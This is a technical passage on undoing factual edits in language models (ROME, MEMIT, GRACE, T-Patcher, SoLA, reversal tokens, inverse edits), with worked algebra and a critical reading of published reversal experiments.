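An update's size relative to the original matrix is the hardest of these traces to determine. Most of the formulas don't specify it, and the norms that Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli measured are per matrix entry, not relative to W. A small update can still stand out if its whole norm lies in one singular component, and attempts to remove edits from a matrix depend on this.

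| Method | Rank of the update | Layers changed | Size relative to the original | Dependence on earlier edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME and r-ROME | 1 | One middle layer (18 in GPT-2 XL) | No ceiling; the original code sometimes gives huge updates | Through the current weights and v*; the key stays the same |
| MEMIT | At most the number of facts in the batch, per layer | Several (3–8 in GPT-J) | No ceiling on weights; shrinks as λ grows | Through the current weights and the keys in later layers |
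| AlphaEdit | At most the number of facts in the batch, per layer | Several (4–8 in Llama 3 8B) | Penalty but no ceiling; the projection can enlarge it | As in MEMIT, plus an explicit term for earlier keys |
| MEND | At most the number of tokens in the edit | Chosen before training, usually the last few | Set by learned step sizes; no ceiling | Through the gradient at the current weights |
| Fine-tuning one layer | Up to full rank with Adam | One, found by search (1 in GPT-2 XL, 21 in GPT-J) | No ceiling; early stopping limits it | Through the current weights |
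| Constrained fine-tuning | Up to full rank | One, found by search (0 in both) | Each weight moves by at most ε | Through the current weights |

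## Undoing an edit with a stored update or a removable module

Someone who saved the update matrix at the time of the edit can ignore most of the differences between editing methods. Call the original matrix W and the saved update $D_1$. The edited matrix is $W + D_1$, and undoing the edit takes one subtraction:

$$(W + D_1) - D_1 = W$$

Subtracting the stored update works for a rank-one ROME update and for the full-rank result of fine-tuning with Adam, even if the update is larger than W. The network doesn't have to respond linearly to small weight changes, because the subtraction restores the original weights, and two networks with the same weights give the same outputs. For a MEMIT edit, the repairer subtracts one matrix per layer, in any order.

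The only loss is rounding, which isn't always negligible. Models usually store their weights as 16-bit numbers, and the common bfloat16 format keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Suppose a weight of 0.001 receives an update of 1. The sum rounds to 1, and subtracting 1 gives 0 instead of the original 0.001. To avoid this, the editor can record the actual difference between the new and old matrices in 32-bit precision (0.999 in this case) or keep a copy of the old matrix.

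In GPT-2 XL, such a copy takes about 20 megabytes, compared with 3 gigabytes for the whole model. The column and row of a ROME update take only 32 kilobytes, but they reproduce only the update defined by the formula, not the rounding that occurred when the editor added it to W.

### When a second edit came in between

Subtraction returns W only if nobody has changed the matrix since the edit. Suppose someone has made a second ROME edit, and a repairer now wants to remove the first edit and keep the second. Both updates are a column times a row:

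$$D_1 = L_1 u_1^\top, \qquad L_1 = \frac{v_1^* - Wk_1}{u_1^\top k_1}, \qquad u_1 = C^{-1}k_1$$

$$D_2 = L_2 u_2^\top, \qquad L_2 = \frac{v_2^* - (W + D_1)k_2}{u_2^\top k_2}, \qquad u_2 = C^{-1}k_2$$

The second line contains $W + D_1$ because the second edit starts from the already edited matrix. With both edits in place, the key $k_2$ gives exactly its target $v_2^*$. Subtracting $D_1$ changes that to

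$$(W + D_2)\,k_2 = v_2^* - L_1\,(u_1^\top k_2)$$

The first edit had already shifted the output at $k_2$ by $L_1(u_1^\top k_2)$, so the second edit closed only the remaining gap to its target. Undoing the first edit removes this shift, and the output at $k_2$ then misses that target.

The first fact doesn't come back exactly either. Its output is now

$$(W + D_2)\,k_1 = Wk_1 + L_2\,(u_2^\top k_1)$$

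where the last term is the second edit's own effect at the first key.

In the 2 × 2 example, W and C are both the identity matrix, and the first edit changes the output for $k_1$ = (1, 0) to (0, 2). That makes $L_1$ = (−1, 2) and $u_1$ = (1, 0). Let the second edit send $k_2$ = (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 1). The edited matrix currently gives (0, 2) for $k_2$, so $L_2$ = (1, 1) − (0, 2) = (1, −1). Before and after the removal of $D_1$, the matrix is

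$$W + D_1 + D_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + D_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the removal, the matrix maps $k_2$ to (1, 1), as intended. Afterwards it maps $k_2$ to (1.6, −0.2), an error of (0.6, −1.2). The repaired matrix maps the first key to (1.6, −0.6) instead of the original (1, 0), and this difference of (0.6, −0.6) comes from the second edit.

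Because C is symmetric, $u_1^\top k_2$ and $u_2^\top k_1$ are the same number, and a single condition makes both errors disappear:

$$k_1^\top C^{-1} k_2 = 0$$

In words, the two keys must be orthogonal under $C^{-1}$, and ordinary orthogonality doesn't guarantee this. For example, if $C$ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal in the ordinary sense but have an overlap of −1/3 under $C^{-1}$. How much the keys of real models overlap has to be measured.

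Two edits to the same subject, such as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue and then her birthplace, are close to the worst case because their keys are nearly the same. Removing the first update then shifts the second edit's value by about $v_1^* - Wk_1$, the full change that the first edit made to its own value.

Some newer editors include the keys of earlier edits when they compute a later one, as AlphaEdit does. According to *BetaEdit* (2026), this removes the overlap between successive updates, whereas updates computed independently interfere increasingly as edits accumulate. This only partly solves the problem of undoing an edit.

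Suppose the second edit in the example must have no effect on $k_1$. Its update then has rows (0, 1.25) and (0, −1.25). Removing $D_1$ now restores the first key's original output, (1, 0), but the second key still gives (1.6, −0.2), because $D_1$ was computed before the second key was known.

A repairer who saved both updates can subtract them to recover W, then make the second edit again from there. In the example, the new column is (1, 1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.2), and $k_2$ gives (1, 1) as it should. The first key gives (1.24, 0.12) instead of (1, 0). This error is ordinary spillover that the second edit would have caused even without the first.

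The formulas above are exact for edits to one matrix. If the edits cover several layers, removing an update from an early layer also changes the keys in the later ones, which adds error that the formulas leave out.

### Keeping edits outside the weights

Another way to make edits removable is to leave the original weights unchanged and store each edit in an added module. Caddeo and colleagues name three such designs: GRACE, T-Patcher and SoLA. Removing every module restores the original weights with no rounding error. Removing one edit among many is harder, and the difficulty is different for each design.

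#### GRACE

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attached a lookup table, or codebook, to one layer of the model. Each entry has three parts:

- a key, which is the vector that entered the layer when the model made the mistake;
- a value, which is a vector that 100 steps of gradient descent have adjusted until the model gives the corrected answer;
- a radius.

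For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the input lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer's output is unchanged.

Hartvigsen and colleagues present easy undoing as a key benefit of GRACE, since one can detach the codebook. Their experiments track the codebook's growth but don't test a rollback. Detaching the whole codebook must work, because the weights never changed. Removing a single edit is harder because edits can share an entry, and deleting an entry undoes every edit in it. If a new mistake falls close to an existing key and needs the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius instead of adding a key. In a test on the question-answering dataset zsRE, 1,000 edits were stored in 137 entries, an average of about seven per entry. Many of the edits that share an entry may be rewordings of one question, which a repairer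 would want to remove together anyway, but GRACE doesn't guarantee that they are.

Edits also change one another's radii. Suppose a key has a radius of 3, and a new edit with a different answer adds a key at a distance of 4. To keep the two regions apart, GRACE sets both radii to 2. If someone later deletes the new key, the old one still has a radius of 2, so an input 2.5 away from it no longer gets the corrected answer it got before the new edit. Undoing one edit exactly would therefore require a log of the radius changes.

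#### T-Patcher

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, added neurons instead. Their method, T-Patcher, freezes the model and gives its last MLP block one new key and value for each mistake, or one for each wrong token when the model generates text. The block's output for an input q becomes

$$FF_{\text{patched}}(q) = FF(q) + a(q)\,v_p, \qquad a(q) = \text{Act}(q \cdot k_p + b_p)$$

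where $k_p$, $b_p$ and $v_p$ are the patch's key, bias and value, and Act is the block's usual nonlinear function. Deleting the neuron deletes the last term.

Patches can interfere with each other, as ROME edits can. If an earlier patch also activates on the input of a later edit, deleting it changes that edit's output by $a(q)\,v_p$, just as removing a ROME update changes it by $L_1(u_1^\top k_2)$. But this interference is much easier to avoid with patches. With the common ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, a patch has no effect on any input for which $q \cdot k_p + b_p$ is zero or less. These inputs make up a half-space, whereas a ROME update has no effect only where $u_1^\top k_2$ is exactly zero.

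A patch has to be trained not to fire on unrelated inputs. Huang and colleagues penalise a patch for firing on up to 40,000 saved inputs from other examples. With this penalty, a model kept 99.6% of its original accuracy on unseen questions after about 140 edits in a row. Without it, the model kept 15.4%, because patches fired on unrelated inputs.

A patch sometimes fixes more than the mistake it was made for. On one long stream of questions, the original model made 2,766 mistakes, but T-Patcher needed 2,308 edits because earlier patches had corrected some of the later mistakes. Deleting a patch may therefore bring back errors that were never recorded.

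Huang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the original model on all the mistakes once enough patches have accumulated, then discarding the patches. This saves space and keeps the edits, but it moves them into the shared weights, where no one can remove an individual edit by deleting a neuron.

#### SoLA

Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, gave every edit its own LoRA module, a small low-rank add-on to a weight matrix. Where the original layer computes $Wx$, the layer with an active module computes

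$$Wx + BAx$$

with two thin matrices B and A, here of rank 4. Their method, SoLA, trains the module on the edit, freezes it, and stores it with a key, the hidden vector at the last token of the input. At inference, the first edited layer compares the new input with all the keys. If the nearest is less than 0.01 away, its module switches on in every edited layer. To undo the edit, one deletes the key.

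Luo and colleagues demonstrate this on five edited zsRE questions. Deleting the keys for four of them restored the original answers, while the fifth edit, whose key stayed in place, kept its new answer. Asked for the constellation of the star Nu Cancri, for example, the model answered "Hydra" before the edit, "Cancer" after it, and "Hydra" again once the key was deleted. Five questions are very few, but the design makes any other result unlikely, because once a key is gone, only another key within 0.01 of the input could still change the answer. The claim to be the first method with reversible edits is harder to accept, because Hartvigsen and colleagues had already written about detaching a codebook.

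### What removable edits cost

A removable edit needs a rule for which inputs it applies to. It can miss paraphrases if its radius is too small, or apply to unrelated inputs if its radius is too large. Hartvigsen and colleagues edited a classifier of US Supreme Court documents 381 times, then tested it on older documents that needed no correction. Accuracy on those documents fell from 99% to 81%, although none of the classifier's original weights had changed. Detaching the codebook would restore the 99% accuracy, but it would also bring back the mistakes that the edits had corrected.

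SoLA's threshold of 0.01 is strict, which should protect unrelated inputs but make paraphrases more likely to be missed. The evidence on paraphrases is a two-dimensional plot in which five questions lie near their rewordings. Such a plot can't show that the distances are below 0.01.

*MELO* (2023) also uses LoRA modules, but its keys are the centres of clusters of edits, which shift as new edits arrive. Luo and colleagues found that the more these centres shifted, the more often MELO retrieved a different module from the one it had assigned during editing. Deleting the module on record for an edit might therefore leave the one actually in use untouched. SoLA avoids this problem because its keys never change.

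Storage grows with the number of edits. In the zsRE test, each GRACE entry took 1,537 numbers, and the whole codebook came to 0.35% of a model with 60 million weights. T-Patcher made its models 1.4% and 4.5% larger after long runs of edits. Luo and colleagues report 0.08 million extra parameters for SoLA, but that figure counts only the module being trained, not the ones already stored. With their settings for GPT-2 XL, a rank-4 module on two layers has 64,000 numbers, eight times as many as a ROME update. If each of the 1,392 sentences in their test on that model had its own module, the total would be 89 million, or about 6% of the model.

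GRACE also slowed a small model by a factor of 1.32, and the slowdown didn't get worse as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries. *MELO* criticises both GRACE and T-Patcher for long training times when there are many edits. The published timings support this criticism better for T-Patcher, which needed 7 to 19 seconds per edit, than for GRACE, which needed 0.13 seconds on a larger model.

### Edits made in the prompt

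An edit can also work entirely through the prompt, leaving the model unchanged. In-context knowledge editing puts the new fact and a few worked examples before the question, and the model usually answers accordingly. Whoever controls the prompt can undo the edit exactly by deleting the added text. A user who reaches the model through someone else's service may never see that text.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, looked for a way to cancel such an edit while the text stays in the prompt. They insert one or more "reversal tokens" between the added text and the question. In the first version, these are new vectors that correspond to no word in the vocabulary. Training adjusts only these vectors and leaves the model alone. It minimises

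$$KL(P_r \,\|\, P_o) + KL(P_n \,\|\, P_o)$$

where $P_o$ is the model's output distribution for the bare question, $P_r$ the distribution with the edit and the reversal tokens in front, and $P_n$ the distribution with only the reversal tokens in front. The second term is there so that the tokens do no harm when the prompt contains no edit.

In the second version, the tokens must come from the model's ordinary vocabulary, so that anybody could type them. The table gives the average percentage of CounterFact prompts on which the next token matched the one the model gives for the bare question.

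| Prompt | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, no reversal tokens | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Edited, with trained vectors | 66.7 | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| Edited, with vocabulary tokens | 38.3 | 42.9 | 0.6 |
| Not edited, with trained vectors | 84.3 | 86.3 | 91.5 |
| Not edited, with vocabulary tokens | 74.6 | 69.7 | 75.7 |

Trained vectors work well on the two larger models, even when only one vector is used. On GPT-2 XL, the result depends heavily on the random starting point. Vocabulary tokens sometimes work on the two GPT models but have no effect on Llama 3.1. The best single token, which marks the beginning of a text, restored 75.7% of the answers on GPT-2 XL and 61.1% on GPT-J. This is plausible because in training that token often signals that a new text is starting and the previous one no longer matters. Adding it to edited prompts in GPT-2 XL raised attention on the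 question from 15% to 38% of its normal level.

In the rows for unedited prompts, even the trained vectors change between 8% and 16% of the answers, although there is nothing to undo. Youssef and colleagues suggest detecting edits first and adding the tokens only when an edit seems likely. A simple classifier that uses the ten highest next-token probabilities detects edits with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) above 80% on all three models. Since the detector and the tokens both make mistakes, the combination would still be much less reliable than deleting the text. The trained vectors also require access to the model's internals, which users of someone else's service don't have.

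### The recoverability factor

*On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, the 2026 paper whose recoverability factor is 1 for full recovery and 0 for none, goes further than recommending removable parts. It describes changes to shared weights as structurally irreversible. The factor compares the model after a reset with the model before it:

$$RF = 1 - \frac{KL(f_0 \,\|\, f_{\text{rec}})}{KL(f_0 \,\|\, f_{\text{adapt}})}$$

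Here $f_0$ is the original model, $f_{\text{adapt}}$ the changed model and $f_{\text{rec}}$ the model after the reset, and each divergence is an average over a fixed set of prompts. If the divergence from the original model is 0.5 after the change and 0.1 after the reset, RF is 0.8. The paper gives the range as 0 to 1, but a reset that increased the divergence would give a negative value.

The experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. In one arm, the experimenter changed the weights directly, at three strengths. The KL divergence from the original rose from 0.17 to 14.7 on the smaller model and from 0.36 to 15.6 on the larger one. RF was 0 every time, and also after ordinary fine-tuning. In the other arm, the change was in a separate low-rank module. After the module was removed, the divergence was below one millionth and RF was 1.

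Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The main result for the weight changes is a recoverability of 0, but another table gives 30% on the smaller model, 40% on the larger one and 10% on a third model with 7 billion weights. One figure for partly removed modules is a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) of 9.63, although the paper gives the measure's maximum as log 2, or about 0.69.

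Even without these problems, the contrast between 0 and 1 would depend on whether anyone had saved the original parameters or the update, not on where the change was made. Since nobody had kept the original parameters, $f_{\text{rec}}$ is the same model as $f_{\text{adapt}}$, so the fraction equals 1 and RF must be 0. If someone had saved the update, subtracting it would make $f_{\text{rec}}$ equal to $f_0$ up to rounding, and RF would be 1, or very nearly, even for a change to shared weights.

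Conversely, if someone adds the product BA of an always-active LoRA module to W and discards B and A, the model's outputs stay the same up to rounding, but there is no longer a module to unload, and the same protocol would give an RF of 0. The same change in behaviour can therefore score 1 or 0, depending on whether somebody kept a separate record of it. A practical advantage of a removable module is that its record can't go missing while the edit is in use, because the edit needs the module to work.

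The paper also offers a general argument, and it does restrict this one to cases where no copy of the weights exists. Recovering the old weights is then a hard inverse problem, so nothing guarantees success. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that every attempt must fail. A single-layer MEMIT edit of one fact is a counterexample. With $u = C_0^{-1}k$, its formula gives

$$Wk = (1 + u^\top k)\,W'k - (u^\top k)\,v^*$$

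In the 2 × 2 example of a MEMIT edit, this is 2 × (0.5, 1) − (0, 2) = (1, 0), the original value. Anyone who knows Wk can compute the update and subtract it from the edited weights, which recovers all of W without a copy of the original.

But this works only for someone who knows k, $C_0$ and v* exactly, which amounts to having a record of the edit after all.

Without any record of the edit, the goal is usually to restore only the model's old answers, not its old weights. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) takes this approach to factual edits by training a single mask that switches off a small set of weights in the edited model. The mask is meant to make the original object more probable than the edited one again, including for facts not used to train it. If it works on those facts and also brings the outputs as a whole closer to the original model's, it would give an RF above 0 for shared-weight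 edits whose record is lost.

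## Undoing an edit by editing the fact back

Someone who has lost the stored update but knows which fact it changed can still make an inverse edit, for example by setting Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue back to French. This usually restores the old answer but almost never the exact old weights. For ROME, a few lines of algebra show the difference that remains in the weights.

### Two ROME edits at the same key

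After the first edit, the matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,u^\top}{u^\top k}$$

and it maps k to exactly v*. The inverse edit starts from W', uses the same key and writes a new value, $v_{\text{back}}$:

$$W'' = W' + \frac{(v_{\text{back}} - v^*)\,u^\top}{u^\top k}$$

Putting the first line into the second makes v* cancel:

$$W'' = W + \frac{(v_{\text{back}} - Wk)\,u^\top}{u^\top k}$$

The weights return to W only if $v_{\text{back}}$ equals Wk, the original value vector. Knowing that the original object was "French" isn't enough to determine that vector, since many other vectors would also produce "French".

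The last formula is also what ROME would give for a single edit to the original model with $v_{\text{back}}$ as the target. So the repaired model is the original model plus one edit, which inserts a fact the original model usually already had.

In the 2 × 2 example, W and C are the identity matrix, k is (1, 0), and the first edit changes its output from (1, 0) to (0, 2). Suppose the inverse edit finds $v_{\text{back}}$ = (0.8, 0.1). The repaired matrix is

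$$W'' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the model answers "French" for this subject whenever the first number is larger than the second. It answers "French" before the edit, "English" after it, and "French" again after the inverse edit, so the repair passes a check of the model's answer. The weights are still off by −0.2 and 0.1, an error about a tenth as large as the edit itself. The key (0.6, 0.8) originally gave (0.6, 0.8), and the edit changed this output to (0, 2). After the inverse edit, the key gives (0.48, 0.86), so most of the spillover is gone too.

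How close $v_{\text{back}}$ gets to Wk depends on the search that finds it, and ROME's search isn't designed to recover the old value. The main term it minimizes is the negative log-probability of the target object, which keeps falling as that probability approaches 1. If the original model gave "French" a probability of 30%, the search will raise it well above that.

The other term is meant to preserve the model's general description of the subject. It compares the result with the model just before the current edit, which for an inverse edit is the already edited model. After the *Sonic Drift 2* edit, for example, this term would favour keeping text that describes the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

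The cancellation also requires both edits to use the same key. If the second run draws new text snippets, its averaged key is slightly different, so the two updates have different row directions and part of the first edit stays in the matrix even when the value is exactly right.

Editing a fact back requires knowing its original object. In the setting of *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), the repairer knows only the subject and relation of each edit to be reversed, and would have to look up the old objects elsewhere.

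### Extra errors with MEMIT

MEMIT doesn't hit its targets exactly, so it would miss even if someone handed it the original value vector. For one fact in one layer, let $a = u^\top k/(1 + u^\top k)$, the fraction of the gap that a single MEMIT edit closes. The first edit moves the output to $Wk + a(v^* - Wk)$. An inverse edit aimed at exactly Wk removes the fraction a of that error, which leaves

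$$W''k = Wk + a(1-a)(v^* - Wk)$$

In the 2 × 2 example, a is ½, so the output goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then back only to (0.75, 0.5). A quarter of the original gap remains, which is the worst case. At a = 0.95, less than 5% remains, and repeating the inverse edit would shrink the gap further.

Spreading the edit over several layers creates an error that repetition may not remove. MEMIT recomputes the keys after every layer it edits, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes, so in GPT-J it computed the original layer 4 update for the key that the edited layer 3 produced. If an inverse edit restores layer 3 perfectly, the key entering layer 4 returns to its value before the first edit. The new layer 4 update is computed for that key, so it has a different row direction from the old update and can't cancel it. If the inverse edit leaves layer 3 partly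 changed, the keys may match better, but layer 3 is still wrong.

A small example shows the effect. Say the first edit added (−1, 2) times the row (1, 0.1) to a later layer, because the key there was (1, 0.1). With the earlier layer restored, the key is (1, 0), and the inverse edit adds (1, −2) times the row (1, 0). The sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -0.1 \\ 2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.1 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

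The output for the subject's key (1, 0) is exactly right again, but the output for the key (0, 1) is still off by (−0.1, 0.2). No test on the edited fact would detect this error.

AlphaEdit penalizes changes at the keys of earlier edits, so an inverse edit would also have to work against that penalty unless the repairer first deleted the original edit's key from the record.

### The experiment by Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori

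In July 2026, Caddeo and colleagues published a test of inverse edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using 1,000 CounterFact cases. For each case, they scored the original model, made the edit and scored the model again. They then swapped the true and false objects in the edit request, ran the same editor again and scored the model a third time. They reset the model between cases but never restored saved weights within a case.

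ROME edited one fact at a time, while MEMIT edited facts in batches across layers 13 to 17 of GPT-2 XL and layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. Caddeo and colleagues don't report the batch size and leave its effect to future work. They also fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J, a method they call FT-L, but lost 141 of the 1,000 cases to memory errors.

Their protocol includes scoring the original model, but the published tables give success scores only for the edited and reverted models. Meng and colleagues had tested the same two unedited models on other samples of CounterFact, so the table below uses those results for the original models. To make the scores comparable, every number is the percentage of prompts on which the original object is more probable than the edited one. Each cell gives the scores for the original, edited and reverted models, in that order.

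| Method and model | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 77.8 → 0 → 99.9 | 75.3 → 2.3 → 96.1 | 78.1 → 75.6 → 78.4 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 77.8 → 5.5 → 98.9 | 75.3 → 19.2 → 96.2 | 78.1 → 77.0 → 78.4 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 83.7 → 0 → 99.9 | 81.4 → 0.2 → 97.9 | 83.0 → 79.0 → 83.9 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 83.7 → 0 → 99.7 | 81.4 → 4.5 → 98.3 | 83.0 → 81.3 → 83.5 |
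| FT-L, GPT-J | 83.7 → 0 → 100 | 81.4 → 3.0 → 99.5 | 83.0 → 10.2 → 99.3 |

The inverse edit works on the edited fact itself. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, for example, it put the original object ahead of the replacement again in 99.9% of cases.

But that is too high for a return to the original model. Caddeo and colleagues define a model as reversible if the reverted version behaves about as the original did on every measure. The original GPT-2 XL preferred the true object in only 77.8% of cases, so in roughly 22 cases out of 100 the inverse edit created a preference the original lacked. Sampling differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large, because Meng and colleagues ran unedited GPT-J on 10,000 cases in the MEMIT paper and got 84.8%, about one point from the 83.7% in the table.

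The paper's combined editing score, the harmonic mean of the three success measures, has the same problem. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, it rises from 89.65% after the edit to 90.46% after the revert, which Caddeo and colleagues take as a sign of substantial functional reversibility. The unedited model would score about 77% with the true object as the target, so a higher score here means the repaired model is further from the original.

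The neighbouring subjects are better evidence for reversibility. With ROME and MEMIT, their scores return to within about a point of the original level. However, CounterFact's neighbours all share the original object. If an inverse edit towards "French" spills over onto Léon Blum and Montesquieu, it makes "French" more likely for them too and raises the neighbourhood score. This spillover can offset damage from the first edit and look like a recovery, and an average can't show whether each answer came back.

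With FT-L, the edit left the original object ahead on only 10.2% of neighbour prompts. The revert raised this to 99.3%, far above the untouched model's 83.0%, so at least 16% of neighbour prompts probably ended up with a preference that the original GPT-J didn't have. Caddeo and colleagues say that the revert effectively realigns the model to the original fact, but they warn against reading the jump as a simple improvement. The result is better described as fine-tuning pushing nearly every neighbour towards the new object, then towards the old one.

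The name FT-L may also mislead. Caddeo and colleagues ran it without the limit on weight changes, which makes it plain fine-tuning. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues reported a neighbourhood score of 10.3% for plain fine-tuning and 78.6% for the constrained version. Nobody has reported how well the constrained version's edits revert in this test.

Caddeo and colleagues also ran paired significance tests. On the success measures, these tests compare the edited model with the reverted one, so they don't directly establish whether the model returned to its original state. That requires comparing the reverted model with the original.

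### Perplexity after the revert

Caddeo and colleagues do compare perplexity with that of the original model. They divide each model's perplexity by the original's, so a full recovery would give a ratio of 1.

| Method and model | Median, edited | Median, reverted | Largest, edited | Largest, reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 1.00008 | 1.00008 | 80,459 | 3,834 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 1.00008 | 1.00015 | 1.0008 | 1.0014 |
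| ROME, GPT-J | 1.00010 | 1.00038 | 1,204 | 1,229,461 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 1.00027 | 1.00032 | 1.0022 | 1.0049 |
| FT-L, GPT-J | 1.021 | 1.079 | 1.68 | 2.53 |

In four of the five rows, the median is further from 1 after the revert than before it, and in the fifth it is the same. For ROME on GPT-J, the typical excess over the original model's perplexity grows almost fourfold, from 0.010% to 0.038%. The increase is too small to notice in the model's text, but it is systematic across the cases (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁴²), and it moves perplexity further from the original's. The excess is much larger with FT-L, where the reverted model's perplexity is typically 8% above the original's.

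We would expect this if an inverse edit is a second edit rather than the removal of the first. It doesn't prove that the reverted weights are further from the original ones, because perplexity doesn't measure distance between weights. Caddeo and colleagues had both sets of weights and could have subtracted one from the other, but left that to future work.

### When the model collapses

The largest ratios come from a few ROME edits that make the model collapse. Caddeo and colleagues take their collapse threshold, a perplexity of 1,000, from *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), which found that single ROME edits on CounterFact could break each of the three models it tested. For both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, 0.4% of the ROME-edited models were collapsed after the edit, and 0.4% after the revert. MEMIT and FT-L caused no collapses.

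The same four cases caused the collapses in both models. The perplexities below are averages over the two.

| Prompt | Change of object | After the edit | After the revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chicago is a twin city of" | Warsaw to Istanbul | 1,380,000 | 75,000 |
| "Arthur is located in" | Illinois to California | 27,600 | 17,800,000 |
| "Moscow is a twin city of" | Amsterdam to Miami | 1,610,000 | 418,000 |
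| "Bay, which is located in" | Philippines to Italy | 19,300 | 124,000 |

Caddeo and colleagues suggest that the relations cause the problem. A city can have several twin cities and a country contains many places, so a change to one of these links might spread to others.

A simpler and better explanation is that all four subjects are single words at the very start of the prompt. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* found this pattern in nearly all the ROME collapses on these two models. Those collapses happened because ROME's original code mixed two keys. For a subject in first position, the averaged key $k$ and the bare key $k_o$ are very different, which makes the denominator $u^\top k_o$ tiny. On GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in collapse cases and 9.60 in normal ones. Using the averaged key throughout reduced the highest perplexity on the collapse cases from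 26,085 to 71, just above the original model's 69. The facts and relations were the same in both runs, so the relations can't have been the main cause.

If Caddeo and colleagues' implementation mixes the keys in the same way, the algebra also explains why editing back doesn't rescue the model. The first edit maps $k_o$ to v*, so after the inverse edit the matrix is

$$W'' = W + \frac{(v_{\text{back}} - Wk_o)\,u^\top}{u^\top k_o}$$

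The revert divides any error in $v_{\text{back}}$ by the same tiny number as before. On the GPT-2 XL averages, this makes the error about 240 times as large as in a normal case, so even a slightly wrong $v_{\text{back}}$ can leave the model broken. The search for $v_{\text{back}}$ also has to run inside a model that no longer works. This would explain the mixed results in the table, where the revert reduces the damage for Chicago and Moscow but increases it for Arthur and Bay. The ratio of 1.2 million on GPT-J must come from Arthur, because the other three averages are too low to include it.

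Caddeo and colleagues say in their abstract that parametric editing can be both stable and reversible, but in their discussion they say that the revert is not a complete behavioural inverse. The results support the discussion, because an inverse edit reliably puts the original object back ahead of one particular rival but doesn't necessarily make it the model's first choice.

### Round-Edit, an earlier test of the same idea

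One study of models after a revert has existed since 2023, although Caddeo and colleagues write that such studies are lacking. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an edit and then its inverse, a procedure they called Round-Edit. They also used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but with a different kind of fact, where every question had several correct answers.

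One of their prompts concerns the awards that the Israeli writer Uri Avnery received. The dataset lists five correct answers, among them the Sokolov Award and the Right Livelihood Award. The first edit replaces the Sokolov Award with "Hero of the Mongolian People's Republic", and the second puts the Sokolov Award back. If the second edit undid the first, the other four awards would return to their original probabilities.

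To check this, Li and colleagues took the probabilities of the correct answers, rescaled them to add up to 1, and compared the distribution P before the two edits with the distribution Q after them. They call the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two the distortion:

$$D = \tfrac12 KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 KL(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P + Q)$$

The published values go as high as 16, far above the measure's maximum of about 0.69, so Li and colleagues presumably multiplied them by 100. On that scale, the distortion is about 10 if three correct answers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% before the edits and 90%, 6% and 4% afterwards.

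The ignore rate is the share of the other correct answers that end up less probable than they were originally. The failure rate is the share of cases in which more than half of those answers end up less probable. Li and colleagues used two sets of 2,500 cases each. In the easy set, the temporary false object is similar in meaning to the correct ones, and in the hard set it isn't. The table gives their results for GPT-J on the hard set. Success is the usual comparison of two objects' probabilities.

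| Method | Success (%) | Distortion | Ignore rate (%) | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 16.12 | 97.48 | 97.32 |
| MEND | 99.12 | 14.35 | 87.64 | 86.56 |
| ROME | 99.80 | 13.95 | 78.98 | 77.60 |
| MEMIT | 99.72 | 13.50 | 72.03 | 70.44 |
| MEMIT with several correct answers | 80.34 | 2.72 | 3.84 | 1.12 |

An editor can succeed on more than 99% of its edits and still make most of the other correct answers less probable. The distortion was about half as large on the easy set (6.91 for ROME) as on the hard one. Results for ROME on GPT-2 XL were similar, with distortions of 7.78 on the easy set and 14.86 on the hard one.

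The ignore rate counts every drop in probability, however small, so two edits that nudged each probability up or down at random would give a rate of around 50%. MEMIT's 49.98% on GPT-2 XL's easy set is therefore no evidence that it suppresses the other answers in particular. The rates for fine-tuning are far too high for random changes to explain.

These results agree with the overshoot in Caddeo and colleagues' success scores. The second edit raises the probability of one object, but its objective has no term that preserves the probabilities of the other correct objects. A test question with only one correct answer would not detect the loss of the others.

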